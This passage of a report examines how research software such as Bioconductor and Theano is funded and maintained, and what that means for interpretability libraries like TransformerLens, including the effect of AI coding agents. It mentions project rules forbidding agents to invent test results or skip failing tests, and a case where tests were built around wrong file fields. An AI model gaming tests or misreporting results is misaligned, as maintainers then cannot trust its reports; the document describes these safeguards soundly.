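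Two decades of grant renewals gave Bioconductor time to build a professional team, but not permanent funding. By October 2025 the team had applied for another five years. According to Bioconductor's minutes from that month, no time or money was explicitly allocated to maintaining the core packages. The old grant then ended before NIH had reviewed the application. In March, Bioconductor's *Bioc Technical Advisory Board Minutes* (2026) reported that NIH had released money carried over from earlier, enough to continue past the review "but at reduced effort".

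When Bioconductor announced its April 2026 release, it had no active machines for daily Windows builds and planned to test packages through another system. The change may have been part of a planned modernisation rather than a result of the funding gap.

Other grants help, but they often pay for specific new work. NIH renewed a cancer genomics project with $5.2 million, CU Anschutz reported. CZI money paid for GPU machines and two people who support developers and users, according to Doyle and the core team in *Bioconductor Notes, December 2025*. New work can also add to the upkeep, so Bioconductor asks anyone planning a grant application to check with the core team early if the work would need its machines or long-term help.

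### Theano: a laboratory that stopped

Theano is the closest parallel to an interpretability library. Yoshua Bengio's laboratory at the Université de Montréal began developing it in 2007. Researchers described a neural network as a set of equations, and Theano turned them into fast code and calculated how to adjust the weights during training.

Google released TensorFlow, a rival framework to Theano, in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017. Both had paid teams that a university laboratory couldn't match, and both built on ideas that Theano had helped establish. In September 2017, Bengio announced that the laboratory would stop developing Theano after version 1.0, which came out that November, and would do minimal maintenance for one more year.

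Most Theano users could move to TensorFlow or PyTorch. The developers of PyMC, a statistics library built on Theano, tried to rebuild it on TensorFlow, but gave up in 2020 and took over Theano's code instead. PyTensor, a descendant of that code, is still in use. Theano's code survived because another active project depended on it and had its own developers and a fiscal sponsor, NumFOCUS.

### Programmes that pay for research software

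The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) ran the largest programme of its kind, Essential Open Source Software for Science. It gave $58 million to more than 230 projects over six rounds, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026). CZI's *Essential Open Source Software for Science* lists all six rounds. CZI provided most of the money, though Wellcome helped pay for the sixth round. The programme's team has now moved to Renaissance Philanthropy to run a successor, the Open Source for Science Fund.

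The new fund started with $20 million, mainly from Wellcome and Biohub, the biomedical research organisation that Chan and Zuckerberg also founded. Its first call offered up to $250,000 for specialised tools and up to $1 million for widely used libraries. CZI's programme spent nearly $10 million a year on average, so without more donors the new fund could match that for only about two years. In June the Bioconductor board noted that the fund's programme officer might merge applications from Bioconductor.

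The Sloan Foundation still supports open-source software, both by paying developers and in other ways. For example, it gave $2.1 million to create a network of offices across the University of Texas system that help researchers publish and manage open-source code (Sloan Foundation, 2026).

NSF's Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation programme pays for research software and includes grants for making it sustainable. Its Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems programme helps existing projects set up an organisation to manage them, with up to $300,000 for planning and $1.5 million for carrying out the plan. Neither programme is meant to provide permanent support. Grantees at an NSF meeting in August 2024 complained that people saw these sustainability grants as the "end of funding" and recommended making them the next step in maintaining software, according to *2024 NSF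 CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC* (2025).

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays for engineers rather than projects. Its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software began in 2022 with $40 million over five years for engineers at four universities. These engineers work on software for several research groups. The original commitment ends around the end of 2026.

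The German government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in October 2022, with €11.5 million for its first year. The fund buys maintenance through contracts that last 6 to 24 months and are worth at least €50,000. In 2024 it became part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, which added a fellowship that pays maintainers directly.

The UK's Software Sustainability Institute trains researchers, campaigns for better software careers and runs the £4.8 million Research Software Maintenance Fund. The Bioconductor board listed the fund among its funding leads in May 2026. The institute's director also advises the new Open Source for Science Fund (Barclay, 2026, *Announcing the Open Source for Science Fund*).

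| Programme | Sums | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CZI's Essential Open Source Software for Science | $58 million over six rounds | Replaced by the Open Source for Science Fund |
| Open Source for Science Fund | $20 million to start | First call opened in May |
| Sloan Foundation | $2.1 million for the Texas network | Active |
| NSF's open-source ecosystems programme | Up to $1.5 million per project | — |
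| Schmidt Sciences' virtual institute | $40 million over five years | End of its original term |
| Sovereign Tech Fund | €11.5 million in its first year | Active |
| UK Research Software Maintenance Fund | £4.8 million | Active in May |

Maintenance remains hard to fund even in established sciences. *Perspectives on Sustainable Computational Science and Engineering* (2026) describes a gap between grants for new software and support for large existing packages, and recommends funding calls for maintaining such software. TransformerLens has the same difficulty raising maintenance funds from AI safety donors.

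### Whether the money improves maintenance

Much of the evidence about these programmes comes from the funders. In *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software for Science*, CZI reviewed 193 grants worth $51.8 million. Grantees reported that the money helped them recruit contributors, and nearly half of the funded proposals led to work with other open-source projects. But grantees have a reason to speak well of a funder they may need again, and their reports don't show what they would have done without the money.

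*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) is a more rigorous study, though its author works for the Sovereign Tech Agency, whose fund it evaluates. It compares 12 repositories from four funded projects with 62 unfunded repositories, matched on measures such as how many other packages depended on them. The funded projects are the Python Package Index, its Ruby equivalent RubyGems, the programming language Fortran, and curl, a tool for transferring data.

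Records of each repository's activity went back to 2015. A statistical model identified patterns over time in the unfunded group and estimated how closely each funded repository had followed them before its contract. It then projected the funded repositories' activity without the money. The estimated effect is the difference between their actual and projected activity.

| Measure | Estimated effect of funding | p-value |
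|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code | +144% | 0.006 |
| New pull requests | +138% | 0.038 |
| Accepted pull requests | +176% | 0.040 |
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the funding made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the first four effects are statistically significant. But testing seven measures makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. With the threshold divided by seven to allow for this, only the increases in code changes and new issues remain significant.

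The contracts paid people to work on the code, so an increase in activity is expected, but the number of contributors hardly changed. Domenech Burin concludes that existing developers did most of the funded work and that money alone doesn't remove the shortage of maintainers. The estimated effect on closed issues is positive but very uncertain, so funding may still reduce backlogs. The study doesn't measure whether projects last longer.

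Other research on this question also has ties to the funders. Paul Sharratt, who co-wrote *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source Software Development* (2024), works for the same German agency. Osborne cites conflicting studies on small donations. Some found faster replies to issues and more maintenance, while another found a trivial effect overall.

The evidence on survival covers more projects but is less direct. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* followed 18,247 scientific projects and counted a project as abandoned after six months without a change. Projects survived an average of 6.4 years within a 15-year window, ranging from 3.9 years for code written for a single publication to 7.4 years for shared infrastructure. Computer science had the shortest average of any field, at 5.7 years.

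In one study, projects whose README mentioned a publication or funding had about a 10% lower risk of abandonment at any given time than otherwise similar projects. The study combined the two, so the difference may have little to do with money. Projects with a core developer who used a US government email address had a 14% lower risk. Those with a core developer who used a US academic address had an 8% higher risk, possibly because students and postdocs leave when their posts end. These are correlations, and a project that already looks healthy may find it easier to attract government developers or a grant.

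### How interpretability tools compare

| | Older scientific projects | Interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Scikit-learn has 2.5 billion downloads | More than 500 public repositories rely on TransformerLens, by one user's count |
| Companies that could pay | Banks, manufacturers, technology companies | A few AI companies, many with private tools |
| Methods | Many remain useful for decades | Some lose popularity within a year or two |
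| Career credit | A growing profession of research software engineers | Mostly research papers, with a few engineering posts |
| Governance | Committees or elected boards with public procedures | Mostly informal decisions by maintainers |
| Legal home | NumFOCUS, companies, research institutes | Ashgro for Decode, Northeastern for nnsight, none confirmed for TransformerLens |

Download counts overstate how many people use scikit-learn, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Still, the gap in users is enormous, and scikit-learn needs many users because very few of them pay. Sifted names Spotify, Booking.com, JP Morgan and BNP Paribas as users. Of these four, only BNP Paribas is among the company sponsors that scikit-learn lists for 2026.

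An interpretability consortium would have far fewer possible members, but each could afford much more than a typical research laboratory. Three companies paying scikit-learn's old minimum fee of €30,000 would roughly cover one maintainer at the 2024 TransformerLens rate. Neuronpedia could most easily justify such a fee because AI companies already use it to present their research to the public. Companies with internal tools would be harder to persuade to fund TransformerLens, though they might pay to make it easier to hire people who can already do interpretability work.

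The speed of change in interpretability is a more serious obstacle. Someone who learned linear regression from an early version of scikit-learn can still use what they learned. Interpretability researchers widely adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023 and 2024, then moved some of their attention to transcoders and other methods. A five-year grant for an SAE library could outlast much of the interest in SAEs. Funders could reduce this risk by paying for work that most methods need, such as loading models and reading activations, or by letting maintainers change their plans during the grant.

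Like Theano, an interpretability library can lose its users because a company releases something better, even if the library has money and capable maintainers. Researchers would benefit if the new tool were open and the company maintained it. If the company later lost interest, as Google did with Lucid, researchers would need someone to take over the code, as the PyMC developers did with Theano.

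### Careers, governance and legal homes

The term "research software engineer" came out of a 2012 workshop of the Software Sustainability Institute. It described people in universities who spent most of their time writing software but held research posts, in which promotion depended on papers. Many universities now have groups of these engineers, who can work for several laboratories at once. When a project ends, the engineer can stay with the group and start another project.

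NDIF already employs research software engineers. Meyer and Larson did similar work on TransformerLens without a university post or a clear route to promotion. Developers can earn academic credit through the *Journal of Open Source Software*, which reviews and publishes short papers about research software. A new TransformerLens paper there could name the people who built version 3, who are missing from the library's standard citation.

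Funders can also encourage institutions to value this work. The 2024 NSF meeting recommended valuing software like papers in grant reports, and *Perspectives on Sustainable Computational Science and Engineering* recommends that funders require grantees to list their software, its status and its licence. These changes would not pay maintainers directly, but they would make it easier for universities to justify employing them.

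A governance document sets out who makes a project's decisions and how new people join that group. NumPy's steering body decides how to spend money and who may change the code. Bioconductor has separate technical and community boards and publishes minutes. In August 2026 its technical board was considering a new voting system for its elections. TransformerLens's maintainers have chosen their successors informally. Two maintainers hardly need an elected board, but they would benefit from a page that explains who owns the accounts, who can spend donations and who takes over if both stop replying.

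Decode Research is the clearest case of an interpretability project with a fiscal sponsor. Its sponsor, Ashgro, gives Neuronpedia and SAELens much of the support that NumFOCUS gives NumPy. TransformerLens and nnterp show no public sign of a similar arrangement. University projects such as nnsight and pyvene can have university staff manage their grants.

The NSF funds NDIF, but there is no public record of TransformerLens, SAELens or Neuronpedia applying to CZI, the Sovereign Tech Fund or the Open Source for Science Fund. Unsuccessful applications are often private, so some may have applied. CZI wanted software that biomedical researchers used, and its successor, the Open Source for Science Fund, is also starting with the life sciences. An interpretability library might qualify if biologists used it to study models of proteins or DNA. The Sovereign Tech Fund chooses software that much other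 software depends on. Its work on the Python Package Index helps interpretability projects indirectly, because most of them publish their releases there.

### Arrangements the field could copy

Fiscal sponsorship is the easiest model to copy because it works for small projects and usually costs nothing until the project receives money. TransformerLens could keep its present maintainers and code while a charity received grants and hired contractors. Sponsorship wouldn't create income by itself. Meyer's grants went through an individual application, but with a sponsor, a grant could belong to the project and continue under Larson.

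TransformerLens could also divide responsibility the way Bioconductor does. It could name a volunteer for each architecture adapter, test all the adapters automatically, and mark an adapter as unsupported if it kept failing and its volunteer didn't respond. The core maintainers would still have to run the tests and review changes, but they wouldn't have to repair the adapter for every rarely used model themselves. Some researchers might lose support for a model that only they were studying.

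Shared engineers also suit interpretability software. A university group could divide one person's time between TransformerLens, SAELens and nnsight, which all need updating for new versions of the Transformers library. The engineer would learn all three libraries and could cover for a maintainer who was ill. But the maintainers would have to agree on priorities, and a three-way split might leave each library with too little help during a major rewrite.

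Probabl's model depends much more on scale. Probabl can try to sell extra features to thousands of businesses that already use scikit-learn, but it still found many private investors reluctant. Few businesses have a reason to buy support for TransformerLens.

A core grant like Bioconductor's would also be hard to justify for a single interpretability library, since a team costing $1.3 million a year could easily outnumber the people who know the library's code. A joint application is more realistic. Scikit-learn's maintainers already apply for grants with related projects, according to Goupil. If TransformerLens and SAELens jointly won a $200,000 grant, roughly the smallest Longview usually considers, they would have $180,000 after a sponsor's 10% fee, enough to pay two maintainers for a year at the 2024 rate.

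## What AI coding agents change

Grants, handovers and truck factors matter largely because code is expensive to write and hard to learn. An AI coding agent, a language model that can read a repository, edit its files and run its tests, makes code much cheaper. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that building an interpretability tool often takes just "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". If a student can build a working tool in an afternoon and discard it a month later, donors might reasonably ask why they should pay someone $90,000 a year to maintain a shared one.

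The most direct evidence of how AI coding agents affect this field comes from two projects in 2026. TransformerLens added dozens of adapters with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Neuronpedia now runs its models on an engine written with AI assistance, which replaced its earlier software.

### Adapters written with Claude

When Larson announced TransformerLens 3.0 in April 2026, a Claude-based tool for writing adapters was already in development. A contributor would enter the name of a Hugging Face architecture, and Claude would draft the foundation of its adapter. Larson hoped to eventually automate the whole job.

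TransformerLens has released a command called `/add-model-support` for people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The command is listed in *AGENTS.md*, the project's instructions for AI agents. People who use other agents can follow the same steps in a written guide. The project has not published a success rate for the command.

AI coding agents are well suited to writing adapters. Almost every new model is a variant of an existing pattern, according to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, so an agent can start from the closest existing adapter and change what differs. It can then compare the outputs with those of Hugging Face's version of the model and try again if they don't match, without waiting for a person to judge each attempt.

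In the summer of 2026, a single pull request added more than 50 adapters, more than the whole library had when version 3.0 came out. Its commits list Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as co-author. The new architectures ranged from Meta's Llama 4 to HyenaDNA, which models DNA sequences. The commits don't credit the command, so they are better evidence of what Claude can do for people who know the library than of how well the command works for a newcomer.

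Many of the adapters matched Hugging Face's output exactly. The contributors then tried 67 more models from the new families, and 46 passed every check. Five timed out, and about ten passed the text checks but still needed a test with images. Some of the remaining failures came from faulty uploads, not the adapters.

This batch included the faults in the Trinity and GLM adapters described earlier, as well as an error in the adapter for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. The StarCoder2 error slightly changed the model's predicted probabilities in one mode. The automated checks missed it, and a code review caught it. But the review incorrectly described the GLM fault as silently producing bad numbers, when it actually caused a crash, and flagged a third adapter that had no fault. The contributors settled all three cases by running the code.

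Writing the new adapters also exposed old bugs. ByteDance's Seed-OSS uses dropout, which randomly switches off some values during training and should stop afterwards. Part of TransformerLens never left training mode, so any model with dropout could give different activations on each run. Nobody had noticed the bug until the new adapter failed a test.

The batch also needed tidying because six adapters for translation, summarisation and dialogue models, five of them new, had nearly identical code. The contributors cut them from 948 lines to 282, again with Claude as co-author. An agent can easily produce duplicate code, but when Transformers changes, maintainers may have to make the same repair in every copy.

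Verification did not keep up. During the same work, the registry gained 2,333 models, but only 43 more passed verification, so the verified share fell from 8.0% to 7.1%. Part of the increase came from a new search of Hugging Face, and not every copy of a model such as Llama needs testing. Hardware was the more serious limit. The contributors' test computer could handle only models of up to about ten billion parameters, and every published Laguna model, from the company Poolside, has 33 billion or more. The contributors could therefore test the Laguna adapter only on a tiny model with random weights, the kind of test that the faulty Trinity adapter passed.

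The maintainers' rules for agents suggest what they expect to go wrong. Agents must not invent test results, skip a failing test to get a pass, or dismiss a failure as an old problem. They may not call a numerical difference rounding error "without empirical evidence". Only the verification program may change a model's status in the registry, but TransformerLens' *Model Registry* warns that a small model marked as verified may still have a real bug if its text scores poorly. Because agents can ignore written rules, reviewers rerun the tests themselves.

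### interp-engine

On 31 August 2026, Lin released Neuronpedia's new engine, interp-engine, which reads and changes activations inside the high-speed library vLLM. This is harder than attaching a hook to an ordinary PyTorch model, partly because vLLM processes pieces of text from several users' requests together. A tool therefore has to work out which activations belong to which request.

Ordinary vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. interp-engine offers 34 standard hook points across architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model. interp-engine also finished a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model about seven times faster, with the same outputs. Throughput is the total work done in a given time, so that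 gain probably matters more to a website with many visitors than to a researcher with one prompt.

Lin describes the engine as built from scratch with "carefully directed and validated AI assistance", but doesn't say how many hours it took or what it cost. The engine is good evidence that a very small team can now replace a central piece of infrastructure, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer could, because Lin had run Neuronpedia for three years and knew exactly what the engine had to do. vLLM's developers also still maintain the part that makes the engine fast.

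Lin's team checked the engine by running more than 50 models and comparing the outputs with those of Transformers and other interpretability engines. The comparison scripts are public, and the team plans to repeat the runs periodically. The team found several incorrect outputs from the other engines and helped fix them. Lin does not name the engines or describe the errors, so researchers who used those engines can't tell whether the errors affected their past results.

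These errors suggest that a maintained library isn't necessarily correct. Other people's engines had users and maintainers but still gave wrong answers until someone wrote a competing engine to compare them with. Coding agents make rewriting an engine less work, so people can make such comparisons more often.

But the comparison was possible only because other engines existed. When two engines disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong, and the fix reaches users only if a maintainer accepts it and publishes a release. When they agree, that is some evidence that they are correct, but not proof, since two engines that borrow the same code from Transformers can share the same mistake.

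The new engine adds to the maintenance work. Lin expects to add new models as they appear and keep improving the engine's speed, because Neuronpedia relies on it, so Neuronpedia's donors are now supporting an inference engine as well as a website.

### Several tools for the same job

At least three other projects read activations from a fast inference engine. *vLLM-Lens* and IBM's *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) both plug into vLLM. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes a fork of SGLang, vLLM's main open rival. Goodfire chose SGLang because it judged that SGLang would need fewer changes. The company wanted to process tens of thousands of pieces of text per second with a trillion-parameter model, and existing research libraries were unlikely to be fast enough.

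Small, overlapping tools are now appearing quickly, though AI agents are not necessarily the cause. The field already had three libraries for training SAEs before agents were very useful, and companies often want code that fits their own systems. Among the new tools, InterpKit offers one-line experiments on any Hugging Face model, and InterpLens, listed on PyPI, adds an interactive display to models loaded through TransformerLens or PyTorch. In response, Neuronpedia started Interpretability Explorer, a public directory of tools, papers and replications, which also needs editors.

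Agents can make incompatibility between libraries less of a problem by translating experiments from one library to another. But a translation can run without errors and still be wrong. The change to version 3 of TransformerLens showed that two versions of a model can make identical predictions from different activations, and an agent that checked only the predictions would miss the difference.

*vLLM-Lens* reports that coding agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals, which have little documentation. A library that hides those internals behind a few well-documented commands gives an agent fewer chances to make mistakes. Lin expects many people to use interp-engine just by adding its name to an agent's prompt. Zach Goldfine's MechInterp-Replication gives agents a standard structure for repeating published experiments and includes a prompt that users can copy. Agents may therefore increase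 demand for shared tools even as they make private ones easier to write.

TransformerLens lets a laboratory keep its own adapter in a separate package and register it when the program starts, as explained in the library's *External Architecture Adapter Registration*. The laboratory doesn't have to fork the library or wait for Larson to review the adapter, but nobody else tests it.

### Trials with experienced developers

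The best-known measurements of how AI affects this kind of work come from METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

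Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them faster. Maintainers' own impressions are therefore poor evidence of whether AI speeds up their work.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
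|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant never completed a task on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

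Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven take nine hours each and three take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the study, METR measures a drop from 70 hours to 63, a saving of only 10%.

Measuring time was also difficult. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, or ran several agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long one task took. Others said the quality of the finished code differed, including how many tests they wrote.

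Both trials used models older than Claude Fable 5, so they can't show how much time an agent saves a maintainer at the end of 2026. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, updated in October 2026, also concludes that METR's later estimates do not settle the size of current gains. Dubach also cites DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which linked AI adoption to more frequent delivery and to less stable software. For an interpretability library, instability could mean a numerical fault that nobody notices for months.

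### Contributions that take longer to read than to write

METR measured the time of the person doing the task, but a pull request also takes the reviewer's time. Agents have largely removed the effort of writing a pull request. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (Wolf, 2026), a post for GitHub, describes that effort as an imperfect filter that protected maintainers.

By early 2026, several projects were restricting contributions. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Godot, a free game engine, complained of exhaustion and low morale. RedMonk, a firm that analyses the software industry, describes three other projects. Ghostty, a terminal program, permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code. The founder of tldraw, a drawing tool, decided to close all pull requests from outsiders automatically.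 Because of a flood of poor AI-written reports, curl ended a programme that had paid $86,000 over six years to people who reported security flaws.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, complained that the people behind such reports would argue at length for their finding but rarely write a fix or help with the project in the long term (quoted in Geerling, *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*). This affects succession as well as workload, because occasional contributors have often later taken over projects. A maintainer who stops accepting contributions from strangers also excludes possible successors.

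GitHub now lets maintainers limit pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off. Some projects have kept contributions open but set conditions. The maintainers of FastAPI, a Python library for building web services, may close low-effort AI submissions and block the accounts that sent them.

Maintainers can adopt these policies and still find AI useful. Ghostty's maintainers use it every day. According to Schmalbach, Stenberg later credited AI analysers such as AISLE and ZeroPath with helping to fix many bugs and find several confirmed security flaws, and found that AI review of pull requests improved curl's code. The usefulness of an AI finding depends largely on whether somebody checks it before passing it to the maintainer.

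Interpretability libraries have fewer users than curl and do not pay for bug reports, so they are less obvious targets for AI-generated submissions. None appears to have stopped accepting contributions from outsiders. But far fewer submissions than curl receives could overwhelm a team of one or two maintainers. TransformerLens's maintainers have so far chosen to give agents instructions instead of banning them.

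An early version of the pull request that let the Jacobian lens read an additional file format looked for fields that real files did not contain. Its tests used a sample file with the same wrong fields, so a maintainer who trusted the passing tests would have published a feature that rejected real files. Larson's comments led the contributor to copy the format exactly. The commits name Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a co-author, but it is unclear whether the model or the contributor made the original mistake.

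### When a shared library is still worth paying for

If writing code becomes nearly free, the comparison depends mostly on checking. Suppose N laboratories would otherwise each write and check their own code for k new architectures a year, and each check costs c. A shared maintainer who costs M a year saves money if

N × k × c > M

If checking one architecture properly takes two working days, for example, each check costs $800 at $50 an hour, the rate in METR's second trial. With M at $90,000, the shared maintainer is cheaper once the laboratories would otherwise make more than 112 checks between them. At three architectures each, that takes 38 laboratories. If agents cut a check to two hours, or $100, the threshold rises to 900 checks, or 300 laboratories.

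Many of the repositories that rely on TransformerLens probably belong to finished projects, so the number of active laboratories is uncertain. The answer also depends heavily on how much agents reduce the work of checking, which none of the trials measured. The formula assumes that laboratories would do the checks, but many would skip them, saving work at the expense of reliable results.

Disposable tools make sense when mistakes are easy to see or matter little. NP-Feature-Compare, which displays two Neuronpedia features side by side, doesn't need a yearly grant because users can check the display against the original pages. A tool that alters activations in the middle of a model is less suited to being disposable, because a wrong intervention can produce a plausible result.

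Having more than one shared library may also be useful. When everybody used TransformerLens 2.1, they all had the same numerical inaccuracies. Researchers can find such errors by comparing two or three independent engines, as happened with interp-engine. Thirty engines would probably be worse than three, because few people would test each one and researchers would spend more time working out why their results differed.

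Agents are most clearly useful when a library has lost its maintainer. An engineer with an agent might update Lucent to work with current versions of PyTorch in days, while a volunteer working alone might never find the time. The agent could also explain unfamiliar code, which would reduce the risk when only a few people understand a library. But the engineer would still need the owner's permission to publish the repaired version under the old name, and users would still need someone to contact when the output looked wrong.
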